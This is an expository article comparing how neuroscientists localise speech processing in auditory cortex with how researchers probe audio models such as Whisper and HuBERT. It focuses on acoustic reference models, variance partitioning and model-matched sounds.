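# Locating computation beyond acoustics in audio models with full access to every unit, compared with auditory neuroscience

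## Localising a function in auditory cortex and in an audio model

Localisation is the branch of neuroscience that studies which brain region or cell performs which function. In hearing, a long-running question is where the brain goes beyond simple acoustic features (how much energy a sound has at each frequency, and how fast that changes) and begins to treat the sound as a word, a voice or a melody. The answers so far are partial and come from noisy recordings of small samples of neurons.

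Engineers have trained artificial neural networks to transcribe speech and label everyday sounds. As with auditory cortex, researchers can ask which part of such an audio model responds in ways that an explicit set of acoustic features cannot account for. They have far better access to the model than to a brain, because they can read every number the network computes, play it exactly the same sound again, and overwrite any of those numbers while it runs. How much this access helps depends on what they claim to have located.

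### From the ear to the cortex

Hearing begins in the cochlea, the coiled organ of the inner ear. Different frequencies shake different points along its basilar membrane, and the hair cells at each point convert the vibration into impulses in nearby fibres of the auditory nerve, as *Exploring neural oscillations during speech perception via surrogate gradient spiking neural networks* describes. Neurons are therefore arranged by frequency from the start, and this arrangement, called tonotopy, persists as far as the cortex.

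According to a 2026 review, *Auditory Evoked Potentials Across Cognitive States*, the signal from the ear passes in order through the cochlear nuclei, the superior olivary complex, the lateral lemniscus, the inferior colliculus and the medial geniculate body before it reaches the cortex. The medial geniculate body is part of the thalamus, the brain's main relay to the cortex. Neurons at these five stations have therefore done a good deal of auditory processing before cortical processing starts.

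The medial geniculate body projects to primary auditory cortex point to point, in order of frequency. Neurons in this cortex often have more complicated tuning, such as responding best to several frequencies (reviewed in *Signal processing and stimulation potential within the ascending auditory pathway*). Primary auditory cortex lies on Heschl's gyrus, a ridge deep inside the fold above the temporal lobe. Nonprimary auditory cortex surrounds it and extends onto the superior temporal gyrus, on the outer side of the brain, where surgeons can reach it much more easily. According to *Functional connectivity across the human subcortical auditory system*, primary cortex is the last structure with a fine-grained frequency map. Farther from primary cortex along the superior temporal gyrus, responses depend on longer stretches of sound and become more specific to categories.

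Recordings from human cortex give evidence against the strict sequence of stages that models of speech perception usually assume. Hullett, Leonard and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel encoding of speech in human frontal and temporal lobes*, describe the standard hierarchy as running from thalamus to primary cortex, then to the lateral temporal cortex and finally to the frontal lobe, and ask whether direct parallel routes exist beside it. Hamilton, Oganian and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and distributed encoding of speech across human auditory cortex*, had already recorded from 636 electrode sites in nine patients and found that a patch at the back of the superior temporal gyrus responded to the start of a sentence about as early as primary cortex did. If the patch depended on input from primary cortex, it should have responded later. Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that this timing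 evidence is only correlational, but it makes the order of processing in the cortex uncertain.

Most of the human evidence comes from three recording methods. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. These changes are a slow and indirect sign of neural activity. Electrodes on the surface of the cortex measure electrical activity with precise timing, but each one combines the signals of thousands of neurons. Single-neuron recording uses thin probes in the tissue to detect the impulses of individual cells, but it covers a few hundred cells at most.

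### From waveform to output in an audio model

A digital recording is a long list of air-pressure values. An audio model turns that list into an answer through a series of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before. Training sets the multipliers used in that arithmetic, which are called weights. Most models first cut the sound into short slices of time called frames and compute a set of numbers for each. Here, a unit is one number that the model computes at one place in one layer for one frame. Its value for a particular sound is its activation.

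CochCNN9, a sound classifier that Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) trained for *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, is a fairly simple audio model. A hand-designed imitation of the inner ear first turns sound into a cochleagram, a picture of the sound's energy over time and frequency. The layers after that are convolutional: each multiplies a small patch of its input by a set of learned weights, adds up the results, and repeats this with the same weights on the next patch. Pooling steps merge neighbouring values, so deeper units each cover a longer stretch of sound on a coarser grid. One version of the model ends in three sets of output units, for 794 words, 433 speakers and 517 kinds of sound, and each output unit's activation represents the probability of its label.

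Whisper, the speech recogniser that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, has an encoder that processes the sound and a decoder that writes the text. It takes audio in 30-second segments, at 16,000 values per second. It computes the energy in 80 frequency bands for each 25-millisecond window, and a new window starts every 10 milliseconds, so each segment gives 3,000 frames. The frames then pass through two convolutional layers. The second moves two frames at a time, which leaves 1,500 frames, one for every 20 milliseconds of audio.

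The encoder then applies a stack of transformer blocks. In each block, an operation called attention gives every frame a weighted mixture of information from the other frames, and a further calculation updates each frame separately. The largest version of the encoder has 32 blocks with 1,280 units per frame. For half a minute of sound, each block outputs 1.92 million activations, for a total of about 61 million over the whole stack, not counting the intermediate values inside the blocks.

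The decoder produces the transcript piece by piece, using both the encoder's output and the text so far. It is partly a language model, a system that predicts likely next words, so it can use the preceding words to identify an unclear sound. If Whisper transcribes a mumbled word correctly, the transcript alone doesn't show whether the knowledge it used is in the encoder, the decoder or both.

The two models also differ in how closely a unit's position corresponds to the part of the sound that affects its activation. A unit in an early layer of CochCNN9 depends only on a small patch of the cochleagram. In Whisper's encoder blocks, attention connects all the frames, so a unit at the 10-second mark may depend on sound from 2 or 28 seconds into the recording.

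There is some reason to compare the layers of such networks with brain regions. Tuckute and colleagues used activations from each stage of many models to predict the fMRI responses of 28 people to 165 natural sounds. In most models, the middle stages best predicted primary auditory cortex and the deep stages best predicted nonprimary cortex. However, some otherwise excellent models predicted the brain responses poorly, and a good prediction shows only that two sets of responses vary together over the sounds tested. The match between deep stages and nonprimary cortex is therefore a reason to look in the deep layers, but it doesn't establish what those layers do.

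### Four different claims about location

"Speech is processed here" can mean at least four things: an observer can decode a property of the sound from activity in this place, a particular unit or neuron here responds to the property, this place is the first to compute it, or the system's output depends on this place. Each is a localisation claim, a statement that a named part of a system carries, computes or is needed for a named property of sound. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024), a survey of neuroscience methods that could be used to study artificial networks, therefore treats decoding, measuring selectivity and causal manipulation as separate tools.

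Decoding is the weakest of these. In *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex*, Leonard, Gwilliams and colleagues (2023) recorded 685 neurons at nine sites in the superior temporal gyrus while patients listened to spoken sentences. From the neurons' activity, they could accurately reconstruct the speech's spectrogram, its energy over time and frequency. This shows that acoustic detail is present in a region better known for speech, but not that anything downstream uses it. Decodability also means almost nothing unless the decoder is restricted, because the auditory nerve already carries whatever a listener needs to recognise a word, and a sufficiently powerful decoder could recover the word from there. Researchers therefore usually insist on a simple decoder, a plain classifier or regression trained on the activity.

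In the same recordings, Leonard and colleagues found neurons that fired for the nasal consonants /m/ and /n/, and others that fired for fricatives such as /s/ and /f/. These neurons preferred groups of sounds with shared acoustic and phonetic features, and none responded to only a single consonant. A neuron that fires for nasals may be responding to a speech category or to a pattern of acoustic energy that nasals happen to have. Selectivity can only be judged relative to the sounds in the experiment, and the 200 English sentences contain few sounds that resemble a nasal acoustically without being one.

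To claim that a region is the first to compute a property, a researcher must show that nothing upstream computes it. Sound direction is the clearest auditory example. A neuron can compare a sound's arrival at the two ears only if signals from both reach it, and *Cholinergic modulation in the vertebrate auditory pathway* reports that the superior olivary complex takes input from the cochlear nuclei on both sides and carries out computations for locating sounds. Most of the evidence in this case comes from the wiring. Wiring can't provide the same support in the cortex as long as nobody knows whether the superior temporal gyrus receives its input through primary cortex or separately. An audio model avoids this uncertainty because its layers run in a known order, so block 12 cannot influence block 11 within a single pass through the encoder. (Whisper's decoder requires more care because the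 text it has already produced goes back in as input.) The researcher must still show that the earlier layers lack the property, and that again depends on the readout.

Showing that a function depends on a site requires interfering with that site. *Causal evidence from invasive recordings reveals distributed acoustic feature encoding* (Hect, Silliman and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-year-old patient who had lost much of her left anterior and middle superior temporal cortex to earlier surgery. A remaining site in the posterior superior temporal gyrus responded more to voices than to other sounds, while a site in primary cortex responded strongly to both, with no preference. Electrical stimulation of either site made her worse at telling voices from other sounds, and the two impairments did not differ significantly. Stimulation of a control site in the frontal lobe had no significant effect.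 A map of voice selectivity would have left out the primary site, even though her judgements depended on it.

It is less clear how far that result generalises, because it comes from one patient with unusual anatomy. Hect and colleagues also point out that current at the primary site could have disturbed the voice-selective site through the strong connections between them, so they conclude only that the circuit as a whole is necessary. Other stimulation studies have produced conflicting results for primary cortex. In seven patients, Hamilton and colleagues found that stimulating primary cortex made them hear sounds that were not there but left speech perception intact, whereas stimulating the superior temporal gyrus impaired it. *Language prediction mechanisms in human auditory cortex* reports that stimulation in and around Heschl's gyrus did disrupt speech comprehension in three patients.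 They had trouble repeating sentences and naming things from a spoken definition, but not naming pictures. They also reported buzzing and ringing, which alone could have made them miss words. After decades of work, it is still an open question whether speech perception depends on primary auditory cortex, because the studies have few patients, use different tasks and apply current that spreads.

### What changes when every unit is open to inspection

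Full observability here means being able to record every unit, replay any sound exactly, and change any activation during a run. Recording provides evidence about decoding and selectivity, and also about first computation when it covers every layer. Changing activations provides evidence about dependence. Researchers do this by ablation, which removes a part's contribution, or by patching, which puts in a value from another run. Because replay is exact, a researcher can run the same sound through the same weights twice, alter one unit in the second run, and attribute any difference in the output to that alteration.

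*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a short essay by Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lists six advantages of having this kind of access. Olah studies artificial networks and says he knows little about real neuroscience. Researchers can record all neurons for any number of stimuli, without noise or fatigue, and return to the same neurons later. They have every connection and its strength. Many artificial neurons share the same weights, so there are fewer distinct ones to study. Researchers can synthesise an input that strongly activates a chosen neuron. Ablating neurons or setting their values is trivial. Researchers in different places can also work on the identical network, whereas every brain is different and electrodes eventually come out. Olah adds that the work involves fewer moral difficulties than experiments on animals.

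Whisper applies the same weights at all 1,500 frames, so the 1.92 million activations at the output of a block come from 1,280 distinct units, each repeated at every frame. A researcher could plausibly examine 1,280 units one at a time.

Even with full access to an artificial network, it can be hard to tell what a neuron does, and Olah calls separating correlation from causation one of the "thorniest issues" in his own experience with such networks. A neuron that seems to detect dog heads may detect an ear, or fur, or something that merely tends to appear in pictures of dogs. Nobody has a list of the functions a neuron might perform, so an experimenter can't just write down two hypotheses and test one against the other. Olah's remedy is to synthesise an input, starting from random noise and changing it step by step to activate the neuron more, so that whatever appears in it is there because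 it drives the neuron. However, the constraints that keep such images legible also shape them. The method also shows only what a neuron responds to, and a neuron with a clear preference may still have no effect on the output.

Olah has kept to the general position that language models are easier to study than brains. He argued this in 2026 at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference, according to one attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). The attendee, a neuroscientist, agreed with him on the technical point but doubted that it would persuade people who want to understand animals. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *the case for radical optimism about interpretability*, raises a different doubt. It notes that in 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found places in the rat brain where a current acts as a reward, even though their electrodes were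 far coarser than the circuits they touched and they could not pause or copy the brain. The essay acknowledges that publication bias may exaggerate such successes. Still, good access is evidently not necessary for a robust localisation result, and by Olah's own account it is not sufficient either.

All of this requires having the network's weights on a machine the researcher controls, and companies never release many of the audio models they build. Tuckute and colleagues found relatively few public models to compare with the brain, partly because much audio engineering happens in industry, and ended up with nine from outside their own laboratory. Radford and colleagues released Whisper's weights and code, which makes it practical for localisation work. If a recogniser is available only as an online service, a researcher can choose the sounds and read the transcripts but cannot record or change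 any unit.

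## Deciding what "beyond acoustics" is measured against

Every unit in an audio model such as CochCNN9, from the first layer to the word units, is a function of the air-pressure values in the recording, so it is hard to say in what sense the word units go beyond acoustics. The phrase means something only after a researcher has specified a set of acoustic features and the kind of readout that may combine them to predict a unit's response. Together, these make up the acoustic reference model that the response must exceed. The same unit can exceed one reference model but not another.

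### What a fixed encoder can add to a sound

A frozen encoder is one whose weights no longer change. Let S be what the speaker said, X the waveform, and H all the activations in one layer. The encoder computes H from X and nothing else, so a basic theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, applies:

I(S; H) ≤ I(S; X)

Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In words, the activations cannot hold more information about what the speaker said than the waveform does. The same reasoning applies from each layer to the next, so this information cannot increase with depth. For example, no later layer of Whisper can recover what its 80 frequency bands leave out.

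The inequality applies to whole layers, but a single frame can still gain information. Attention mixes information across Whisper's frames, so frame 500 may contain a word's identity at block 20 but not at block 2. At block 2, that information was in other frames.

Training adds two things that the inequality allows. The first is knowledge of which sounds tend to follow which, which the weights acquire from many other recordings. The second is a form that a simple readout can use. Suppose a sound belongs to a category when two frequency bands are both louder than average (+1, +1) or both quieter (−1, −1). The two values fully determine the category, but no threshold on a weighted sum of them separates these cases from those where one band is louder and the other quieter. A unit that multiplies the two values gives +1 for the category and −1 for everything else, so a readout only has to apply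 a threshold to that unit.

This is why the readout has to be part of the reference. A flexible enough readout could predict every activation in the network perfectly from the waveform, because the network itself is such a readout. Against that reference nothing would ever be beyond acoustics. The same problem arises when researchers decode a property from activations. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) examines HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, two speech models that learn from recordings without transcripts. Its main readout has a hidden layer of 256 units, which could do some of the computing itself. For phonemes, the study therefore also trains a readout with the hidden layer removed. (A phoneme is a class of speech sounds that a language uses to tell words apart, such as the /p/ and /b/ of "peak" and "beak".)

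A restricted readout creates the opposite difficulty. Networks are nonlinear, so a weighted sum of acoustic features will miss part of almost any unit's activation. For example, a linear readout of loudness would not fully predict a unit that squares the loudness, but squaring loudness is not speech processing. A useful definition therefore counts a response as beyond acoustics, relative to a named reference, if the reference fails to predict part of the response to new sounds and a stated property, such as phoneme identity, predicts some of that missing part.

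### Six references, from weak to strong

The candidates run from a single number per moment to the whole of an earlier layer.

| Reference | What it contains | What exceeding it shows | What could still explain the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness envelope | Overall sound level over time | The response depends on more than level | Which frequencies are present |
| Cochleagram | Energy in each frequency band over time | The response is more than a weighted sum of recent energy | Nonlinear combinations of the bands |
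| Spectrotemporal modulation filters | Strength of energy patterns at different rates and scales | The response depends on more than these patterns | Features the filters describe badly, such as sudden onsets |
| Acoustic edges, added to the cochleagram | Rises in energy, with falls set to zero | The response depends on more than energy and its onsets | Acoustic features that nobody has tried |
| Untrained control | Activations of the same network with random weights | Training contributed to the response | Training may have produced better acoustic filters |
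| Earlier trained layer | Whatever the network has computed by that depth | The later layer made something easier to read out | The added step may itself be acoustic |

The order is only rough, because each reference leaves out something different. The same name can also mean different things in different studies. Many studies use a spectrogram with bands spaced to suit human hearing instead of a full cochleagram, and they differ in how strongly they compress loud sounds. *Top-down semantic predictions align phonetic neuronal dynamics in human superior temporal gyrus* places acoustic edges where the overall loudness envelope rises fastest, while other studies calculate the rise separately in each frequency band. If an /s/ begins as a vowel fades, energy may rise in the high bands while the overall level falls, so only the band-by-band calculation finds an edge. Model-matched sounds, which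 keep a reference model's time-averaged responses the same while changing the sound, also depend on which reference model is chosen.

*Hierarchical encoding of natural sound mixtures in ferret auditory cortex* (Landemard, Bimbard and Boubenec, 2025) shows how much an acoustic reference can explain. The study used ultrasound to measure blood volume across the auditory cortex of ferrets while they heard changeable foreground sounds, steady background sounds, and mixtures of the two. In higher areas, the response to a mixture was closer to the response to the foreground alone. A cochleagram followed by modulation filters largely predicted this difference between areas, even though it looks as if the cortex is picking out the foreground and ignoring the rest. The foregrounds had more energy in modulations slower than 8 Hz and the backgrounds in faster ones, so areas tuned to different modulations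 will favour one or the other. The same reference did not fully account for the equivalent effect in human nonprimary cortex, so effects that look alike in two species can differ in how much of them the reference explains.

### Dividing up the explained variance

Variance partitioning is the usual way to measure how far a response goes beyond a reference such as acoustics. A researcher fits three models to the same response: one from acoustic features, one from phoneme labels and one from both. Each model then predicts the response to sounds not used in the fitting, and its score, R², is the share of the response's variation that it predicts. The unique contribution of the phoneme labels is the joint model's score minus the acoustic model's score. The contribution that acoustics and phoneme labels share is the sum of their separate scores minus the joint score.

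Here is an invented example for one unit, first with a cochleagram as the acoustic reference and then with edges added to it.

| | Cochleagram | Cochleagram plus edges |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustics alone | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Phoneme labels alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Unique to phoneme labels | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Unique to acoustics | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Shared | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Both columns describe the same unit and the same sounds. The phoneme contribution falls from 0.06 in the first column to 0.01 in the second because the edge features predict most of what only the labels predicted before. A researcher would report phoneme processing from the first column alone, but probably almost none from the second.

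The shared part is much larger than either phoneme figure, and it can't be assigned to acoustics or to phonemes. A unit that responds to nasals would add to it whether the unit tracks the phoneme category or the spectrum. A small unique contribution from phoneme labels is therefore weak evidence that a unit ignores phonemes. If every speaker pronounced each phoneme identically every time, acoustics and labels would carry the same information, and the labels' unique contribution would be zero even for a perfect phoneme detector.

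Brain studies often do the same subtraction with correlations. For example, *Cortical encoding of phonetic onsets of both attended and ignored speech* subtracts the accuracy of an acoustic model from the accuracy of a model with both acoustic and phonetic features, and treats the difference as a sign of "acoustically invariant responses". But the subtraction controls only for the acoustic features in the model, so the responses could still depend on other acoustic features.

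### How acoustic edges explained a gain credited to phonemes

Something similar to the invented example has happened with real data. Earlier studies had found that adding phoneme-based labels to a spectrogram improved predictions of brain responses to speech. Researchers took this as a sign that the cortex converts sound into speech categories before it identifies words. Daube, Ince and Gross (2019), in *Simple Acoustic Features Can Explain Phoneme-Based Predictions of Cortical Responses to Speech*, asked whether a better acoustic description would improve the predictions as much as the labels did.

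They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the weak magnetic fields that neural currents produce outside the head, to record 24 people as each listened to a story lasting about an hour. The benchmark combined a 31-band spectrogram with 23 labels for how a speaker produces each phoneme, such as tongue position and voicing. They compared it with several alternatives, optimizing the settings of each one separately for every listener and hemisphere.

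The benchmark beat the spectrogram alone, raising the correlation between predicted and recorded responses by 0.0093. When Daube and colleagues replaced the 23 labels with a single marker for the start of each phoneme, the gain was still 0.0081, so most of it came from phoneme timing and very little from phoneme identity. They then dropped the transcript and used acoustic edges, the rise in energy in each band. This model beat the benchmark by 0.0073 and also beat a set of 455 modulation filters, which describe the sound patterns of individual phonemes in far more detail. Adding the phoneme labels to the edges raised the correlation by only 0.0013, which was not clearly different from zero.

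Two models can score equally well by predicting different parts of a response, so Daube and colleagues also measured how much of the models' predictive information overlapped. The edge model's predictions contained practically all the information in the benchmark's predictions. The share unique to the benchmark was 1%, with a credible interval that included zero.

An earlier study had decoded from brain recordings whether a phoneme was a vowel, a nasal, a plosive such as /p/ or a fricative. Daube and colleagues did so too, but they could also decode the four classes from the responses that their acoustic models predicted. Even the envelope model, the weakest reference in the series, was enough, and the real recordings contained no useful information about the classes that its predictions lacked. The decoding result was therefore not good evidence of speech categories.

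The main pattern held in 13 other people recorded with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. A spectrogram closer to the one in the original EEG study gave lower scores and a different pattern of results, which was traced to the missing compression of loud sounds. Part of an apparent phoneme effect can therefore depend on whether the spectrogram is logarithmically compressed.

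These results bear more on MEG as evidence than on the cortex itself. MEG sums the activity of very many neurons, and Daube and colleagues analysed a single location in each hemisphere. Neurons in the superior temporal gyrus could respond to phoneme categories without this being detectable in the MEG signal, and some of the neurons that Leonard and colleagues recorded may do so. Daube and colleagues accept that they cannot prove that phoneme labels have no explanatory power of their own, but they argue that anyone who invokes a high-level feature must show that simpler ones do not suffice.

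### Replies that find phonemes after acoustic control

Teoh, Ahmed and Lalor (2022), in *Attention Differentially Affects Acoustic and Phonetic Feature Encoding in a Multispeaker Environment*, tested whether phonetic labels help explain brain responses beyond acoustics, using the same acoustic features as Daube and colleagues but different speech. Daube and colleagues had used a single narrator, whose /p/ sounds much the same each time, so acoustics and labels were hard to separate. Teoh and colleagues used a man and a woman reading two Sherlock Holmes stories at once. Each phoneme therefore varied more acoustically, and labels should help only if the brain responds consistently to the phoneme despite that variation.

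Researchers recorded EEG from 14 people who attended to one voice and ignored another. For the attended voice, 19 phonetic features improved EEG predictions beyond the spectrogram and edges combined (p = 0.0043). They still helped after the researchers added a marker for phoneme timing (p = 0.0076), so phoneme identity mattered in this experiment. The features did not significantly improve predictions for the ignored voice, but a further analysis found that evidence inconclusive.

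Teoh and colleagues regard the difference between the voices as a second argument. They reason that if acoustics explained the apparent phoneme responses, it should do so whether or not the listener was attending to the voice. This is suggestive, but they concede that attention may strengthen responses to some acoustic features more than others. They also grant that they tested only the spectrogram and its edges, and that some other acoustic transformation might overlap with their phonetic features. One obvious candidate is a correction for the size of the speaker's vocal tract, which would make a man's and a woman's vowels more alike. It is debatable whether a reference that included this correction would still be purely acoustic, and the interpretation of the result depends on the answer.

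The second reply uses different measures of phonemes. Tezcan, Weissbart and Martin (2023), in *A tradeoff between acoustic and linguistic feature encoding in spoken language comprehension*, recorded MEG from 24 Dutch speakers who heard stories in Dutch and in French, a language they did not understand. The paper's baseline model used a spectrogram and acoustic edges, to which it added in turn phoneme onsets, phoneme surprisal (how improbable a phoneme is, given the word so far) and phoneme entropy (how uncertain the next phoneme is). Each addition improved predictions of the MEG signal in both languages, but more in Dutch.

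The three phoneme steps added little accuracy. Averaged over the whole brain and all the models, accuracy for Dutch was about 0.0029, of which the phoneme steps contributed about 0.00027. For French, the average was 0.0021 and they contributed about 0.00007. Including regions that barely respond to speech lowers all these figures, but the phoneme steps still account for less than a tenth of the Dutch total.

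A peer reviewer asked why this result contradicted that of Daube and colleagues. Tezcan and colleagues answered that surprisal and entropy may capture how the brain turns acoustic features into linguistic units better than articulatory labels do. That is plausible, but it changes the claim, because surprisal depends on which words exist and how common they are, so a response to it may reflect expectations about words. Only their phoneme-onset step addresses the same question as the earlier study, and it gave the smallest gain of the three.

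The reviewers also pointed out that the Dutch and French recordings differed in sound as well as in comprehension, and one suggested adding French listeners. The authors replied that their acoustic base already accounted for such differences, and that the results held up under extra controls for the speakers. The first part of that reply works only if the base is complete, which is in dispute. *Linguistic structure and language familiarity sharpen phoneme encoding in the brain* comes closer to what the reviewer wanted by comparing Dutch and Mandarin speakers living in the Netherlands as they listen to the same Dutch and Mandarin words. Because both groups hear identical recordings, a difference between them must come from the listeners.

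*Heard or Understood?* found that EEG responses followed acoustic features about equally well for a Dutch story, a story in the related language Frisian and a list of words. Language features improved predictions only for the Dutch story, although some participants understood Frisian quite well, which makes the contrast between the two stories less clear. Together, the replies make it likely that responses to understood speech contain something that spectrograms and edges miss, but it remains open whether this is the phoneme.

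### Phonetic and phonemic: a test with trained and untrained networks

"Phoneme processing" can refer to phonetic distinctions, which depend on how a sound is pronounced, or phonemic distinctions, which depend on the class it belongs to in the language. The two usually agree in English, but not always. The p in "peak" comes with a puff of air, called aspiration. The p in "speak" does not, so it sounds much like the b in "beak". Grouping by pronunciation therefore puts the p in "speak" with the b in "beak", even though it is the same phoneme as the p in "peak".

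Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, used this mismatch to test HuBERT. They trained linear classifiers on its activations to make each grouping for the pairs p/b, t/d and k/g. A classifier could group "speak" with "peak" just by detecting the preceding s, so they added a third group of other sounds that also follow an s and required the classifier to tell all three apart.

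They ran the test on three copies of the network: one trained on speech, one trained on general audio such as everyday noises, and an untrained control with random weights. The control is necessary because even a random network's layers filter the sound, combine the results and spread them over hundreds of units, which can by itself make a property detectable by a linear readout.

The random network scored above chance on both groupings, but below the trained networks. Both trained networks had nearly perfect scores in their middle layers, including the one trained on general audio. On this measure, scoring above the random network therefore shows an effect of training on sound, but not one specific to speech.

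A difference appeared when Martin and colleagues restricted the readout further. They reduced each layer's activations to a few summary dimensions, 16 for the speech-trained and random networks and 8 for the other network. They chose these numbers with separate tests, so that the readout could still distinguish consonants from vowels but could not identify the type of a phoneme several positions away. With so few dimensions, no network scored near the ceiling, and the speech-trained network did best. Its late convolutional and early transformer layers scored higher on the phonemic grouping than on the phonetic one.

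The separate tests also show that a spectrogram alone can be a misleading baseline. The classifier did poorly at basic distinctions such as consonant versus vowel when given plain spectrogram features, but did well when given the random network's activations. A researcher who compared the trained network only with the spectrogram would have credited training with something that random weights can provide.

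The phonemic result is less secure. All the words came from one speaker, and the random and general-audio networks also did better on the phonemic grouping, although neither had learned from speech recordings. Martin and colleagues had expected the reverse. They suggest that the speaker's consonant timing may be unusual, making the p of "speak" and the b of "beak" less alike than they should have been. If so, acoustics alone favoured the phonemic grouping, and the test didn't fully separate the two.

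### When the reference is a trained layer

An earlier layer of the same network seems to be the strongest reference, since it contains every acoustic feature the network has learned to use up to that point. But it may also contain the property the researcher is looking for. Vaidya, Jain and Huth (2022) show in *Self-supervised models of audio effectively explain human cortical responses to speech* that the choice of layer can change the result. They collected fMRI responses from six people listening to more than five hours of stories, and partitioned the variance between HuBERT layers and hand-built features. Articulatory features explained some variance beyond layer 1, but neither they nor spectrotemporal modulations explained any beyond layer 9.

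Layer 9 predicts whatever articulatory features predict because it carries phonetic information itself, so its success does not show that the brain responses were acoustic. A trained layer is a good reference for measuring what a later layer adds, but it is a poor definition of acoustics unless someone has shown that it lacks the property in question.

The same caution applies to a result that seems to favor simple features. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from 1,268 electrodes in nine patients who had listened to a half-hour podcast. The analysis tested how much of the brain activity that Whisper, HuBERT and a similar model, WavLM, could predict was also predictable from features that people can name. Those features predicted nearly all of it for the earliest layers and roughly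 80% for the deeper ones. However, they included phonemes, grammar and word meanings as well as spectrograms and modulation filters. The 80% is therefore the share explained by known features, many of which are not acoustic.

The overlap with low-level acoustic features was greatest in early layers, while the overlap with phonetic, grammatical and semantic features grew with depth. Shimizu and colleagues also found that deeper Whisper layers lost fine acoustic detail and reflected longer stretches of sound. All these figures cover only the part of each layer that helps to predict brain activity, so a unit could be important to Whisper's transcripts without affecting the figures.

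Claims about words are usually best measured against phonemes, because a network that had only learned to recognise short phoneme sequences would exceed any acoustic reference. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) uses regression to remove phoneme information from the activations, then tries to identify the word from what remains. In some layers, accuracy drops but stays well above what guessing from word length or a three-phoneme sequence would achieve. The regression leaves some phoneme information behind, so part of this success may still come from phonemes. However, phoneme decoding is nearly uniform across the middle layers while word decoding varies, which suggests that the two rely on different information.

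### What noise-free recording changes

Much of the dispute over MEG and EEG concerns effects barely larger than the noise. Daube and colleagues could not tell whether a gain of 0.0013 was real, and another hour with the same listeners might not have helped. In an audio model, the only uncertainty comes from the choice of sounds and the fitting of the readout, and adding more speech reduces it. In the invented example, a researcher could then tell whether the phoneme contribution is 0.01 or zero.

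The unexplained variance is also more informative in a frozen encoder than in a brain recording. The two feature sets in the example leave 0.34 of the variance unexplained. Much of that could be noise in a brain recording, but in a frozen encoder it must come from something the unit computes from the sound that neither feature set captures with the allowed readout.

This precision makes statistical significance much less useful. Given enough speech, phoneme labels will probably make a detectable contribution in almost every unit, including units that nobody would call phonemic. The size of the contribution matters instead, and it depends on the reference. A network also allows references that are unavailable for a brain, such as a copy of itself with random weights and a complete record of every earlier layer. With so many options, a researcher can find a reference that supports nearly any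 conclusion, so it is best to choose one before looking at the results. More data cannot settle whether the unit with a contribution of 0.06 over a cochleagram, and 0.01 once edges are included, is "beyond acoustics", so a useful report gives both numbers and names both references.

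## Choosing sounds that separate acoustic from later processing

Speech differs from other sounds in many ways at once. Syllables follow one another at a characteristic rate, which gives speech a lot of energy in slow modulations. The harmonics of the voice form a regular pattern across frequency, and speech contains phonemes and words. If an experimenter plays only ordinary recordings, a unit that responds to one of these properties will seem to respond to all of them. Norman-Haignere and McDermott (2018), in *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations*, call this a stimulus-driven response correlation. It lets a model built on the wrong feature predict a response well.

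### Why perfect recording leaves the correlation in place

In an invented example, half the clips in a sound set are speech, and a unit's activation is 1 for speech and 0 for everything else because of some property of speech that modulation filters miss. Slow modulation is strong in 90% of the speech clips and 10% of the others. A model whose only input is whether slow modulation is strong will predict an activation of 0.9 when it is and 0.1 when it isn't, and will explain 64% of the unit's variance. The unit could therefore be mistaken for one that responds to slow modulation. The opposite mistake is just as easy, because the label "speech" would also explain 64% of the variance of a unit that responded only to slow modulation.

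Recording without noise makes the 64% exact but doesn't change it, and a million more clips of the same kind wouldn't change it either. But a researcher can examine the clips where the prediction fails. In this example, those clips would settle the matter because they include speech with weak slow modulation and other sounds with strong slow modulation. Real exceptions are harder to interpret, because speech with weak slow modulation may be whispered, sung or very fast, and so differ from ordinary speech in several other ways.

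Norman-Haignere and McDermott construct the exceptions. For each natural sound, they synthesise another that produces the same response in the reference model but is otherwise as unstructured as possible. In the example, the synthetic version of a speech clip would keep the strong slow modulation without being speech. The modulation model would predict an activation of 0.9, but the unit's actual activation would be 0.

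### Building a matched sound

The reference in their experiment has two stages. First, a bank of 120 filters imitates the cochlea and produces a cochleagram. Then further filters measure spectrotemporal modulation at nine rates, from 0.5 to 128 Hz, and six scales, from 0.25 to 8 cycles per octave, with separate filters for upward and downward sweeps.

A voxel's fMRI signal changes too slowly to follow these filters from moment to moment, so Norman-Haignere and McDermott treat its response to a sound as a single number, v:

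v = Σ zₖ aₖ, where aₖ = the average over time of g(mₖ(t))

Here mₖ(t) is the output of filter k at time t, g is an unknown function that converts this output into a firing rate, and zₖ is the weight of filter k in that voxel. If a natural and a synthetic sound have the same aₖ for every filter, the model predicts the same v for both, whatever the weights are. Researchers can therefore test every voxel with one set of synthetic sounds, without estimating the weights.

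Because the function g is also unknown, the synthesis matches the whole histogram of each filter's output, not just its mean. If a filter's output is 2, 7, 4 over three moments of the natural sound and 4, 2, 7 over three moments of the synthetic one, any function applied to each value separately will have the same average for both sounds.

The program starts with ten seconds of noise and passes it through all the filters. For each filter, it replaces the smallest output value with the smallest value from the natural sound, the next smallest with the next smallest, and so on. It then rebuilds a waveform from the altered outputs. Because the filters overlap, correcting one filter's output disturbs its neighbours, so the program repeats the cycle 100 times. By the end, the filter amplitudes for the two sounds were almost the same (r² above 0.98). Many of the results still sound unnatural, since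 matched speech lacks the phonemes of the original and matched music lacks its melody.

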